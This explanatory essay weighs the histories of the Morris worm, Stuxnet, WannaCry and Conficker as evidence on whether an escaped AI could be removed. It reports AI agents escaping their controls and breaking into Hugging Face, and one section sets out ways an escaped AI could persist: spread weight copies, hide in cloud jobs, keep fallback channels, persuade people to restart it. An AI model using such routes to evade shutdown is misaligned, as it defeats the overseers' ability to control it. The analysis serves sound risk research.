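# Worms and botnets that escaped their authors as evidence on whether a runaway AI could be removed

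## Background: escaped software, eradication and base rates

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help, over a network or on removable media such as USB sticks. Some worms have kept running for years after their authors abandoned them, despite national campaigns to clean up the infected machines. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cite these worms as evidence on whether anyone could get rid of an AI system that escaped from its developers and began copying itself onto other people's computers. There is no direct evidence on that question.

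Developers already treat a milder version of the problem as an engineering task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, overhauled its emergency procedures in 2026 after a group of AI agents (programs that use an AI model to take actions on their own) escaped their controls and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants shutdown procedures for severe cases that run without human involvement. There is "no single plug to pull," as Axios puts it, because a strong AI system runs across many computers at once, so a company can't stop it by turning off an individual server.

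### Worms, viruses and botnets

Malware is software written to do harm or to use a machine without its owner's consent. The older terms "virus" and "worm" describe two ways it spreads. According to Kelty's *The Morris Worm*, a virus inserts code into another program and reproduces through that program, while a worm is a complete program that reproduces through a vulnerability, a flaw in the software of the machine it attacks.

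Everyday usage of "worm" is looser than the definition above, and some famous cases are hard to classify. ILOVEYOU, which spread in 2000, arrived by email disguised as a love letter in a text file. When opened, it corrupted files on the computer and sent itself to all of the recipient's contacts. TechDaily's *Cybersecurity Legend Hacks Drones* reports that it affected more than 10 million Windows computers. It falls outside the definition because somebody had to open the file, although it spread as fast as many worms. Kelty doubted that "Internet worm" was the right label for Stuxnet, which attacked industrial control software, because somebody had to carry it in on a USB stick. The definition here includes removable media, so Stuxnet counts as a worm.

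Candid Wueest, a researcher at the security company Symantec, described how a worm usually spreads in the BBC's *Why some computer viruses refuse to die*. A newly infected machine scans the internet for other machines with the same flaw and installs a copy on any it finds, and each copy then starts scanning too. A handful of infected machines is enough to restart the process, so a worm can spread again after a cleanup that misses a few.

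In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm from a computer at MIT. It spread to other internet-connected computers running BSD, a variant of the Unix operating system, through flaws in two standard programs: sendmail, which handled email, and finger, which looked up users' names. Morris had designed the worm to go unnoticed, but a design mistake made it produce far more copies than he had estimated, and the copies overloaded every computer they ran on. The slowdown revealed the worm at once, and the people running the computers quickly repaired the flaws. The code contained no commands to damage anything, so all the harm came from the copying.

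Other malware waits for instructions after infecting a machine. A botnet is a set of infected machines that take orders from the malware's operator, typically to send spam or to flood a website with traffic until it fails. The orders travel through a command channel, which can consist of servers, domain names or direct connections between infected machines. If the channel runs through one fixed address, defenders (the security companies, researchers and network operators who work against malware) can have that address shut off, and the operator loses control of the botnet. Malware authors therefore build channels that are harder to close.

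Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows machines in November 2008, generated a daily list of 250 random domain names in its first two versions. The operator needed to register only one of them to send new instructions. Researchers took the program apart and worked out how it generated the names. Paul Vixie, who then helped to run the internet's domain name system, co-ordinated a worldwide effort to register each day's names before the operator could, so that infected machines contacted the defenders' servers instead. A server used in this way is called a sinkhole. It cuts infected machines off from their operator and lets the defenders count them, but the malware stays on each machine until somebody cleans the machine or throws it away.

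### What it means to get rid of a program

"Nobody could stop it" can describe several different situations, and people who use worms as evidence about AI often switch between them without saying so. Three end states and one further step need separate names.

A program is in the first state, loss of author control, when the people who released it can no longer stop or direct its copies. Morris accidentally lost control of his worm within hours or days of releasing it. A working botnet has not reached this state, because its purpose is to let its operator control the infected machines. Defenders who sinkhole a botnet deliberately cause loss of author control, because an infected machine is less dangerous when nobody can direct it than when a criminal can.

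A program is neutralised when copies still exist but nobody can direct them and the serious harm has stopped. One example is WannaCry, a 2017 worm that held infected machines to ransom. It was written to contact a particular web address and to go on spreading only if the address did not answer. A security researcher known as MalwareTech found the address in the code and registered it, which stopped the spread. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage* reports that this neutralised WannaCry without getting rid of it, and that copies on infected machines went on contacting the address. The protection lasts only as long as they can reach the address, so a neutralised program may need somebody to keep it that way.

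"Eradicated" is the strictest of the three and means that no running copy is left anywhere. Nobody can observe this directly. Security companies use networks of sensors to detect malware in circulation, but a worm that the sensors no longer detect may be gone or may remain on a few machines they don't cover.

Recall goes further still, and means that the author withdraws every copy of the released code, including stored copies that are not running. Stored code can start the spread again. Wueest told the BBC that Symantec still occasionally sees viruses written for DOS, the operating system of early personal computers, and he guessed that researchers sometimes find an old disk and run what is on it. Stored code can also be reused in new malware. The source code of Zeus, a program that stole banking details, leaked in 2011, and Martin Lee of the network company Cisco said it was still turning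 up in other people's malware seven years later. Lee expected the same of Mirai, a 2016 program whose source code also leaked and which takes over internet-connected cameras and similar devices by trying their default passwords.

A program that its author no longer controls has not necessarily been neutralised, eradicated or recalled. Its copies can go on spreading and doing damage under the instructions they already carry. Eradication requires the owner of every infected machine to clean it, and some never do. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, by Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, found nearly a million machines still infected with Conficker six years after defenders sinkholed it, though its operators were long gone. Nor can the author recall the program if other people have kept copies, because they can run it again.

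### Reference classes and base rates

An engineer estimating the odds that a new model of rocket will fail on its first flight can start with the share of earlier models that failed on theirs. That share is the base rate. The earlier first flights are her reference class, the set of past cases she treats as similar enough to the new one to supply a frequency. She then adjusts the base rate for whatever is different about the new rocket.

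No AI system is known to have escaped and then survived a determined effort to remove it, so there is no observed frequency from which to estimate the risk of an AI that cannot be shut down. One response is to simulate such an event. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at the policy research organisation RAND, in which participants played a committee of senior US officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can help identify which options a government would have and what it would need to know, but not how often the options would work. To estimate that, people use the frequency of something that has happened. Self-spreading software is the obvious choice because it is software that copies itself and people have tried hard to remove it.

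The worm record bears on only one part of the risk. The probability that the world ends up with an AI it cannot remove is the product of two others:

P(AI escapes and cannot be removed) = P(AI escapes) × P(removal fails, given that it has escaped)

Every worm in the class has already escaped, so the class provides no evidence about the first factor, which depends on the AI's abilities and its developer's security. It may provide evidence about the second.

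The base rate of failure against escaped worms depends on which end state counts as success. In an invented example, twenty worms escape their authors, and defenders stop the serious harm from seventeen and remove the last running copy of eight. The rate of failure to neutralise is then 3 in 20, or 15 percent, and the rate of failure to eradicate is 12 in 20, or 60 percent. If success means recalling every copy, the failure rate is probably 100 percent, since somebody will have kept a sample of each worm. Choosing which programs to count is a separate difficulty, since most malware is short-lived and the best-remembered cases are the ones that lasted.

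### Two readings of the worm record

One view is that viruses and worms prove nobody can shut down code once it has spread. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy argued this on a podcast, responding to the idea that people could simply turn off a superintelligent AI. The blogger shanzson quotes him in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*: "You have a computer virus, you don't like it. Turn it off!" Yampolskiy then invited anyone who disagreed to try turning off the Bitcoin network, the distributed system of computers that records the cryptocurrency's transactions. No single machine is essential to a distributed system, so turning off any one of them would not stop it. On this view, a superintelligent AI would have the same advantage, and it would also be smarter than the people hunting it, could make many copies of itself, and might disable its opponents first.

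A fuller version of the argument compares each way a worm survives with something an AI could do. A worm persists because copies already exist elsewhere by the time anyone tries to shut it down. A trained AI model is also a file, containing its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and once people have shared that file, copies can sit on any number of servers and drives. An AI could run inside what looks like a routine job on a cloud service, much as some malware hides among an operating system's ordinary files. Some malware switches to another command channel when it loses one, and an AI could arrange similar fallbacks through email or other everyday services. ILOVEYOU needed people to open an attachment, whereas an AI could persuade someone to restart it after a shutdown. shanzson adds that an agent holding cryptocurrency could rent computing power on decentralised networks.

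In the discussion under the post, shanzson qualified the claim, suggesting that defenders might be able to shut down a less than superintelligent AI, perhaps by watching for sudden transfers of data as large as a set of weights. That would depend on how centralised the network was and whether the people running its machines could agree to act. Shanzson thought a shutdown might never be possible on a truly decentralised network.

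Many malware defenders see the same history as one of containment. "The age of viruses is firmly behind us," Mikko Hyppönen, a Finnish researcher who has studied malware for decades, told an interviewer. According to the TechDaily article that quotes him, this is because almost nobody writes malware as a hobby any more, and a self-replicating program is practically certain to attract the attention of defenders, who can neutralise it quickly and may also catch its author. The article describes WannaCry and NotPetya, a destructive attack that Russia launched later in 2017, as rare exceptions.

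The main reason for this view is that a traditional worm gets in through particular flaws, and a patch (a software update that closes a flaw) keeps it out of every machine that installs the update. The news site Gizmodo wrote that earlier worms "could be stopped relatively easily" and gave WannaCry as its example, saying that a patch stopped it, whereas PC Gamer credits the registered address. Kelty found the same attitude among computer security researchers generally. They saw the risk from a worm as simply the risk to one computer multiplied by the number of computers it reaches, and believed that users and vendors can and should fix the flaws. Kelty did not fully share their confidence. He thought the field showed a certain hubris in paying so little attention to breakdowns that arise when separate systems, such as a power grid and the computers that monitor it, come to depend on each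 other.

Nobody had eradicated Conficker, the favourite example of a worm that would not die, but security analysts described a worm close to neutralised. Maya Horowitz, a threat researcher at the security company Check Point, told eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* in 2016 that many companies did not rate it a high-priority threat. In *After 12 Years, Malware's puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*, Adrian Liviu Arsene, an analyst at the security company Bitdefender, spoke of its nuisance value and attributed its survival to old machines. The security company Trend Micro described it in 2017 as "background" malware that did most of its damage on outdated systems, but expected it to remain a persistent threat for as long as organisations used them.

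The disagreement has since moved on to worms that contain an AI model. In 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto and the security firm CleverHans built an experimental worm in which a language model chooses how to attack each machine. Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* quotes outside experts on the worm. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology and the source of the headline, argued that patching defeated worms that relied on a specific flaw, but a worm that reasons will look for another way in. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, answered that the worm matches machines against known weaknesses, so prompt patching, strong passwords and a second login check still protect against it. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, added that even basic monitoring could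 flag its scanning and repeated break-in attempts.

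## Case histories: the Morris worm, Stuxnet and WannaCry

People on both sides of this argument cite the same few worms, usually in a sentence each, including the Morris worm of 1988, Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, and WannaCry, from 2017. The Morris worm was a student's experiment, Stuxnet a weapon for sabotage and WannaCry an extortion scheme, but the same five questions apply to all three: what control the author kept over the program, how the author lost it, how far the program spread, how long containment took, and what remained afterwards.

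Worms had escaped their authors before any of these three cases. Researchers at Xerox's PARC laboratory built the first programs called worms between 1979 and 1981. Those worms moved between machines to do useful work, and *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) reports that some "did 'get away' during the tests". Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, helped to fight the Morris worm and wrote two of the main accounts of it.

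### The Morris worm

Morris was a first-year doctoral student when he began writing the worm in October 1988. According to the appeal judgment in his criminal case, *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), he wanted to show how poor security was on computer networks. He meant the worm to spread widely while using little of each computer's processing time.

Morris kept very little control over his worm. Spafford (1991) points out in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the code had no mechanism to halt the spread. It did have a routine to send a message to a computer at Berkeley after roughly one infection in fifteen, which might have let Morris count the copies, but an error kept it from ever sending anything. Spafford thought the routine might equally have been meant to throw suspicion on people at Berkeley.

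Two features should have limited the number of copies on any one machine. Each copy deleted its own files once it was running and stayed only in the computer's memory, so shutting the machine down removed it. According to the court, machines were shut down once every week or two. Each new copy also looked for another copy on the same machine, and if it found one, one of the two would quit. Morris realized that other programmers could keep the worm out by setting their computers to answer "yes, already infected", so he made the worm disregard the check one time in seven. In Spafford's reading of the code, one copy in seven never looked for others and so took no part in reducing the number of copies. Spafford called these copies "immortal".

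The rule might have worked at the rate of visits Morris had in mind. About one in seven of the copies that reach a machine between restarts becomes permanent, so one visit a day and one restart a week would leave a single permanent copy, which few people would notice. The real rate was far higher. On the first night, one machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours, all from Cornell. Had every attempt succeeded, the machine would have held about 32 permanent copies by the end of that period.

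Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main reason machines filled up with copies. Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis, members of the MIT team that took the program apart, blamed the check itself in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) and found several ways it could fail. If a few copies arrived within seconds of each other, each found no established copy and tried to take up that role. One succeeded, and the rest kept running and ignored all later checks. On a slow machine, the exchange between two copies timed out and both carried on. Because extra copies slowed the machine, they made it easier for more copies to stay. Even a copy that had lost the draw did not quit until it had collected its lists of targets and tried a round of password guesses.

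The Morris worm also spread faster from a machine running several copies, because each copy attacked its own random targets. A worm that reliably checked for existing copies would have spread more slowly, but perhaps for weeks before anyone began to look for it.

Morris released the worm in the late afternoon or early evening of Wednesday 2 November. By nine o'clock, Eastern time, it was at Stanford, and by midnight it had reached Berkeley, Princeton, the University of Maryland and the Army's Ballistics Research Laboratory. At the University of Utah, the load average, a measure of how many processes are waiting to run, climbed to 100 in about an hour on a type of machine where it normally stayed below ten. Princeton's main computer crashed when its load average reached 68.

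Morris soon saw that the worm was out of control and telephoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, to discuss what to do. At 3:34 on Thursday morning Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network engineers, saying that there might be a virus loose on the internet and giving three sound steps for stopping it. One step dealt with the flaw in the finger program, which nobody outside Morris's circle is known to have identified by then. No one else described that attack on a public list until about sixteen hours later, that evening.

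Hardly anybody read the warning in time. It was held up at a relay machine that was off the network for most of the crisis. The delivery records that Eichin and Rochlis print show it reaching their part of MIT at 5:59 on Saturday morning, just over fifty hours after Sudduth sent it (their own text gives shorter delays, of twenty hours and then six). By then Berkeley had published a full set of repairs. Morris, the one person who knew exactly how the worm worked, wanted it stopped but could not get his instructions to the people who needed them.

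The Morris worm's traffic was part of the trouble, and the defenders' first reaction made it worse. Many sites shut off their mail because the worm came in through the mail program. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. The worm had other ways in, so a site without mail could stay infected while the repairs, which were sent by mail, failed to reach it or the sites that received mail through it.

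Nearly every account says the worm infected 6,000 machines, a figure that rests on a guess. On the Thursday evening, two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the internet had about 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. The 60,000 came from a talk at an engineers' meeting the month before. The 10 percent, Eichin and Rochlis write, "was a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet, some explaining the calculation and others reporting only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, then repeated the number in its report to Congress, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), which says the worm "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 computers.

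Spafford estimated that the worm infected under 5 percent of the machines on the network, which on the same total of 60,000 means fewer than 3,000. But a message from Stanford claimed that the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on campus and mentioned a figure of about 2,500. If that was right, Stanford alone would account for most of Spafford's total. The worm could run only on Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines with a Berkeley version of Unix, so 60,000 was the wrong number to take a percentage of. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of some thousands of infected machines.

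Containment took about two days. Before six on Thursday morning, less than twelve hours after the first sightings, Keith Bostic at Berkeley had mailed out a repair for the mail program. But at Purdue the worm got back into machines that had the repair. That evening the Purdue group found a simpler defence. The worm needed to create a file called "sh" in a particular folder, and the infection failed if a directory of that name was already there. Berkeley issued its final repairs on Friday afternoon. GAO reported that people had eradicated the worm at most sites after two days, and by the following Tuesday network traffic was close to normal.

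Complete removal took longer. MIT's Statistics Center had tried for some time to clear its machines one by one, but they reinfected each other. More than three weeks after the release, some sites were still off the network because they did not trust their own systems. Monitoring equipment recorded infection attempts, apparently from surviving copies, until early December. The Morris worm was probably eradicated in the strict sense about a month after its release, and the best evidence for this is that the monitors recorded no later attempts.

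Several things made the cleanup easier. Restarting a machine removed the worm, and fixing the flaws it exploited kept it from returning. The people running the machines were often programmers with the source code of the affected software, and many of them knew each other. Participants in a meeting at the National Computer Security Center six days after the release attributed the speed of the response almost entirely to this informal network. The Defense Department's research agency then set up an emergency response team so that the next response would depend less on personal acquaintance. The worm could also have been more dangerous. GAO judged that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage, and Spafford thought its author could have written the missing finger attack on Sun machines within hours.

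Within weeks there was probably no running copy of the Morris worm left, but its code could not be recalled. The specialists at the Security Center's meeting agreed not to hand out their reconstructions of it, and the MIT team kept its version private for fear that somebody would add a destructive line or two and release it again. Spafford regarded this as a delaying tactic. By 8 December he knew of at least eleven reconstructions, and he was sure that at least ten times as many were finished or under way, because the worm had left copies of itself all over the country. The stored copies did little harm, since the flaws they relied on were being fixed.

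### Stuxnet

Stuxnet attacked Siemens software that controls industrial machinery. Its target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, though this took a while to establish. Soon after the worm was discovered, Kelty gave Iran's new nuclear power plant as the example of its target. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it.

Unlike Morris, Stuxnet's authors wanted to reach machines that had no internet connection. Somebody had to carry the worm in on a USB stick, and once it was inside, nobody could count on being able to send it orders. Kelty notes that Stuxnet apparently opened infected systems to outside control, but that is of little use on machines with no connection. Any limits the authors wanted therefore had to be in the code before they released it. They restricted each infected USB stick to passing the worm on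 to only a few computers, and they set an expiry date in June 2012, after which copies would stop spreading.

Stuxnet spread well beyond the plant it targeted. It infected ordinary office computers in Iran and many other countries, which gave security companies the samples they needed to analyse it. It did little on those machines because its destructive part acted only where it found the equipment it was designed to attack. Kelty writes that the worm affected the working of the plant but not of the internet.

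On one account, Stuxnet escaped. Its authors meant it to stay among the machines at Natanz, and a mistake in the code, or an engineer's laptop leaving the building, let it out. On the other account, they accepted the wider spread as a side effect of reaching the target. A worm that has to enter an isolated plant on somebody's USB stick has a better chance if it is on many sticks, and infections among the plant's suppliers and contractors would be the way in. The limits would then have been there to reduce stray infections elsewhere.

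The limits don't settle the matter, because an author would include them whether they expected strays or believed the limits would keep the worm inside. Spafford had met the same difficulty with the Morris worm, when journalists and computer professionals judged from its behaviour that it was a harmless experiment or a prank. He objected that nobody could recover the motive from the code and its effects, though he thought the code made it unlikely that Morris started the worm by accident or meant it to stay small. The comparable inference for Stuxnet is that its authors foresaw some unwanted spread. Only they know how much they foresaw and whether the actual amount dismayed them.

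Stuxnet may not belong in a list of programs that escaped their authors, because the team behind it may have accepted its spread in advance. If so, the team chose to give up control over the stray copies, and the case is weak evidence about how often careful authors fail. If the spread was an escape, a well-funded team that had thought hard about limits still failed to contain its program.

### WannaCry

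Stopping WannaCry did not require its authors' help. Each copy tried to contact a particular web address before continuing, and stopped if it got an answer. MalwareTech registered the address on 12 May 2017, the day of the outbreak, and from then on new copies that could reach the internet stopped. WannaCry's authors could have registered it themselves at any time but never did, and it isn't clear why they included the check.

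WannaCry was contained faster than the Morris worm was in 1988, at least on machines with an internet connection, but the flaw it exploited stayed open wherever people had not installed Microsoft's patch.

Nine years later, WannaCry is still spreading on networks that cannot reach its kill-switch address. Many factories, refineries and power stations keep the computers that run them, known as operational technology (OT), on networks separate from the internet, but a technician's laptop or a USB stick can still bring in an old worm. WannaCry then tries to contact the address, gets no answer and continues to spread. Carhart and Hoff (2026), who work as incident responders at the industrial security company Dragos, write in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* that it goes on spreading indefinitely in these networks.

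WannaCry was neutralised on the open internet within a day, but never inside isolated plants full of unpatched machines, which the owners often can't take out of service. The owners could in principle neutralise it themselves by running a server inside the plant's network that responds to the address the worm checks, but they would first have to know that they had the worm. Carhart and Hoff say that many firms find out only when they install monitoring for the first time.

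Carhart and Hoff give good evidence that old worms still infect industrial sites. Their evidence on how common this is is weaker, because the firms that call Dragos for help are not a random sample of such sites, and Dragos sells the help. They report that abandoned worms still do harm by using up the resources of ageing machines, clogging their networks and making them crash more often. They also warn that a badly planned cleanup can do more damage than the infection.

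Isolation had a similar effect in 1988. Sites that disconnected from the network to keep the Morris worm out, or to keep it in, also cut themselves off from the repairs. Some of them already had the worm, and Eichin and Rochlis describe an isolated machine as a safe haven for it. Disconnecting helps clean machines, but it protects an existing infection from any remedy that arrives over the network.

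### Built-in limits as a means of control

Each of these programs contained something that could have restrained it, and the restraints failed or held for different reasons.

Of the limits built into the three worms, only Morris's check for existing copies was deliberately weakened by its author. He worried, reasonably, that anyone who could imitate the answer that made the worm quit could stop it. People did try to stop the worm with its own internal quit signal, though Eichin and Rochlis report that this did almost nothing. WannaCry was released with such a signal in working order, and a stranger used it against the worm. An author who wants his program to survive attack therefore has a reason to leave out the off switch or damage it, and in Morris's case the damage was a large part of why the worm got out of his control.

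An author who wants to keep control must make sure the signal reaches every copy. A copy of WannaCry stops only if it can connect to one particular address, and otherwise keeps running. The opposite design, in which a copy stops unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue, would have died out inside the isolated plants. Criminals had no motive to build it, because defenders could then have stopped the worm by blocking the signal.

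Stuxnet's expiry date works without a network connection because each copy checks the date against the clock of the machine it is on, which only has to be roughly right. The cap on infections from each USB stick also works offline, since the count is stored on the stick. Nobody can adjust either limit after release. The expiry date does not prevent harm before that date, and the cap does not limit the number of sticks or the copies that spread across a local network. Anybody with the code and some skill can also remove either limit and release a new version. The MIT team feared that somebody would alter the Morris worm in a similar way, by adding a destructive line.

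Morris's other restraint, that every copy died when its machine shut down, worked as he had designed it, but he had underestimated the worm's speed. The limit allowed for a week between restarts, while the worm could fill a machine in an hour, and he had no way to tighten the limit afterwards.

### What three cases can establish

A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible and show how it happens. The Morris worm's author knew the remedy and wanted to send it out, but failed because his own program had helped to clog the network that had to carry it. WannaCry is harmless across most of the world but still spreading in pockets nine years later, because its off switch needs a connection that those pockets lack. Both outcomes are therefore possible for escaped software, and their mechanisms are specific enough that one can ask whether any new program would be exposed to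 them.

All three programs spread beyond their authors' control, but people remember them for that reason, so these cases cannot show how often worms escape. The Morris worm might have done much less damage if Morris had calculated its reinfection rate correctly, or much more if he had added a few lines to delete files.

The individual facts are also less certain than their fame suggests. The best-known number about the Morris worm began as a guess to a television crew, and whether Stuxnet escaped depends on intentions that its makers have never disclosed. Estimating how often removal fails would require many more than three programs, including unremarkable ones, and counts of infected machines that aren't guesses. Conficker comes closest to providing such counts, because the defenders who sinkholed it could log its copies every day for years.

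## Conficker: an abandoned worm followed from 2008 to 2026

Defenders could count Conficker's copies for years by registering domain names that the worm contacted for instructions. Earlier botnets usually contacted a few dozen fixed names, which security companies had learned to block. Conficker's copies instead tried a new list of 250 generated names each day, and whoever had registered a name received their connections.

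Copies of Conficker accepted new code through this channel only if the code carried a valid cryptographic signature, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Presumably only the worm's authors had the key to make one. Anybody else who registered a name on the list could log the infected machines that connected but could not control them. This protected the botnet from rival criminals, and it also prevented defenders who took over the names from instructing the worm to delete itself.

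### How Conficker spread

Microsoft patched the flaw on 23 October 2008, outside its monthly schedule, because attackers were already using it. Conficker appeared about four weeks later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm, quotes figures from a monitoring network at the research institute SRI. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to break into the network, hardly more than the usual number from older malware. By nine the next morning, the figure was 115,000 an hour.

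In January 2009 some 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch, and the patch alone was no longer enough to stop the worm. A second version, B, released on 29 December, could also spread on USB sticks and through shared folders with passwords such as "123456". People who saved their files to a stick before cleaning a computer reinfected it when they plugged the stick back in. Conficker also turned off Windows updates, disabled common antivirus products and blocked the websites of security companies, so infected computers could no longer be cleaned automatically.

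### Blocking the daily list

At first the defenders paid for the domain names they registered. Support Intelligence, a security company, bought 500 a day because versions A and B each had a daily list of 250. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) puts the cost at thousands of dollars a day for the foreseeable future. FireEye had tried the same thing in November 2008 against Srizbi, a spam botnet. It kept the operators out for about two weeks, but they regained control when it could not afford to continue.

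In early February 2009 ICANN agreed to waive its fees, and the registries that run endings such as .com and .org began to block the worm's domain names directly. This was the start of the Conficker Working Group, an informal alliance of Microsoft, ICANN, registries, antivirus companies and academic researchers. Members calculated the lists of names ahead of time, sent each registry its share, and pointed registered names at sinkholes. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it held every name the worm would generate over the next ten days.

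The group had to take every name on the lists because the authors needed only one. Between 12 February and 17 March the lists came to about 17,000 names. The group missed two, on 10 and 17 March, mostly through human error such as mistakes in generating the list. The authors then reached part of the botnet and moved more machines to a new version, C. Some machines had switched before the first mistake. SRI International dated the start to the evening of 4 March, Californian time, and suspected that those machines had also found the update through one of the daily names. The Rendon Group reports that nearly a million machines moved to version C in all. One member wrote to the others on 19 March that they had lost the battle, which was too gloomy, since millions of machines remained on versions A and B.

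Version C was a response to the blocking. From 1 April it generated 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains, many of them national ones such as .cn, and the group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to block them. Most co-operated, but some would not block a name without a court order. Piscitello points out that when the list changes daily, a delay of one day can make blocking ineffective. He concludes that blocking names is a defence that scales badly, because the worm's authors can lengthen the list with almost no effort, while every extra name and registry gives the defenders more work and more chances for error.

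The longer list also made it harder for the authors to reach the infected machines. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so one name that slipped past the defenders would have reached about 1 percent of the C machines on a given day. If the machines picked their 500 at random, the authors would have needed 69 working names to reach half of them. But copies of version C could also find each other and pass on updates directly, which blocking names could not prevent, and some members of the group thought the 50,000 names were a decoy.

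In April 2009 machines infected with version C downloaded a new version that installed a spam program and a fake antivirus product priced at $50 to $100. Asghari and colleagues report that close to a million people bought the fake product. The new version deleted most of itself on 3 May and left version C behind, which suggested to researchers that the authors had rented the botnet out. Police in several countries arrested people connected with the sales in 2011. Conficker's authors are not known to have done anything more damaging with it, and it is unclear whether this was because of the blocking, the publicity or their own plans.

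After that, the version C part of the botnet shrank, but the A and B part did not. The sinkholes recorded connections from over a million addresses with version C in April 2009 and from 300,000 to 400,000 by early December. The A and B machines, which the worm's authors could no longer reach, still numbered in the millions. Members of the group considered cutting the authors off their greatest success and the cleanup of infected machines their biggest failure, though some doubted that cleaning all of them had ever been realistic.

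### Why nobody knew how many machines it had

Published estimates of Conficker's size differed by a factor of five. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's documents, gives figures from a conservative 3 million to 15 million. Piscitello cites about 7 million for October 2009. The Rendon Group gives a range of 5 to 13 million computers behind roughly 6 million internet addresses a year after the worm's release.

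Most of the disagreement about Conficker's size arises because a sinkhole logs the addresses that contact it rather than the machines. Many internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses. In Germany the address typically changed every 24 hours, so one infected computer could appear in a week's log as seven, while a Dutch subscriber could keep the same address for months. Counting addresses can also miss infected machines, because an office, or sometimes a whole internet provider, may put many machines behind one shared address. The Conficker sinkhole recorded 223 million different addresses in 2009 and 120 million in 2013. In six weeks at the end of 2014, when the botnet had perhaps a million machines, the sinkhole recorded 12 million addresses.

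Asghari and colleagues dealt with this by counting the different addresses that appeared in each hour and averaging the counts. Few machines change address within an hour, so a German and a Dutch machine carry about the same weight. The method greatly undercounts infected machines, since most called in only about once a day and many were switched off at any given time. The undercount did not matter for measuring how fast the worm disappeared, because if an hourly count always catches a tenth of the machines, it shrinks by the same percentage each year as the whole botnet.

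### Growth, peak and decline in 62 countries

The logs ran from February 2009 to September 2014 and covered almost every country. They were unusually clean evidence about removal because the worm's authors had abandoned it and most of the global defensive work, such as the patch and the sinkhole, was finished by early 2009. After that, the infection count changed mainly because people cleaned or replaced machines.

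The study covered 62 countries. It started with the 34 members of the OECD (a club of mostly rich states), seven other European Union members, and 23 other countries with many infected machines, but the researchers had to drop India and Malaysia. They dropped India because its internet providers put many customers behind shared addresses, and Malaysia because its counts fell and fluctuated for months at a time, probably because the country was filtering outgoing traffic. India's exclusion matters because the Rendon Group had named it as one of the places with the most infections.

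The sinkhole's servers sometimes failed for hours, and once for several weeks, and each failure looked like a sudden collapse of the botnet. To remove these gaps, the researchers compared each weekly value with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% that differed most. To compare countries of different sizes, they divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

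They tried the models that epidemiologists use for infectious disease and gave them up. The simplest one assumes that a cleaned machine cannot catch the worm again, which was untrue of Conficker, and in some countries quite different settings of the model fitted the data equally well. They settled on a plain description in two parts, with *t* standing for time:

Before the peak: bots(*t*) = K / (1 + e^(−r(*t* − t₀)))

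From the peak on: bots(*t*) = H × e^(−γ(*t* − t_P))

The first line describes logistic growth. The number of infected machines rises at a rate r, fastest at the midpoint t₀, and levels off towards a ceiling K as the worm runs out of machines to infect. At time t_P the second line takes over, and the number falls from H, its value at t_P, by a constant percentage each week, set by the decay rate γ.

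The curve fitted well everywhere, with R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) between 0.95 and 1. Infections peaked around the last weeks of 2010, at levels ranging from 0.01 percent of broadband subscribers in some countries to over 1 percent in others, with a median of 0.1 percent. No outside event seems to have set off the decline. The patch had been out for two years, and the arrests came in mid-2011, after the decline had begun. Asghari and colleagues think the worm had already reached nearly every unprotected machine it could.

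The decline is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means that people were cleaning machines one by one at a steady rate. The exception was China, where the count dropped sharply in late 2010. The researchers found clues that many machines there might have moved to a newer type of address that the sinkhole could not detect, in which case the count would have fallen even though those machines were still infected.

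### The half-life, and the time to the last machine

The median decay rate was 0.009 a week, a decline of 37 percent a year (1 − e^(−0.009 × 52)). Countries at the slow end, with rates around 0.005, declined 23 percent a year, and the fastest declined more than 50 percent.

The half-life T is the time at which e^(−γT) equals one half, so T = ln 2 / γ. At the median rate of 0.009 per week, the half-life is 0.693 / 0.009, or 77 weeks, about a year and a half. The time for N infected machines to fall to one is ln N / γ. For 6 million machines, that is 15.6 / 0.009, or 1,734 weeks, which is 33 years. Counting from the peak at the end of 2010, the last infected machine would disappear in about 2044.

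| Decay rate per week | Decline per year | Half-life | From 6 million machines to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 23% | 139 weeks | 60 years |
| 0.009 (median) | 37% | 77 weeks | 33 years |
| 0.0133 | 50% | 52 weeks | 22.5 years |

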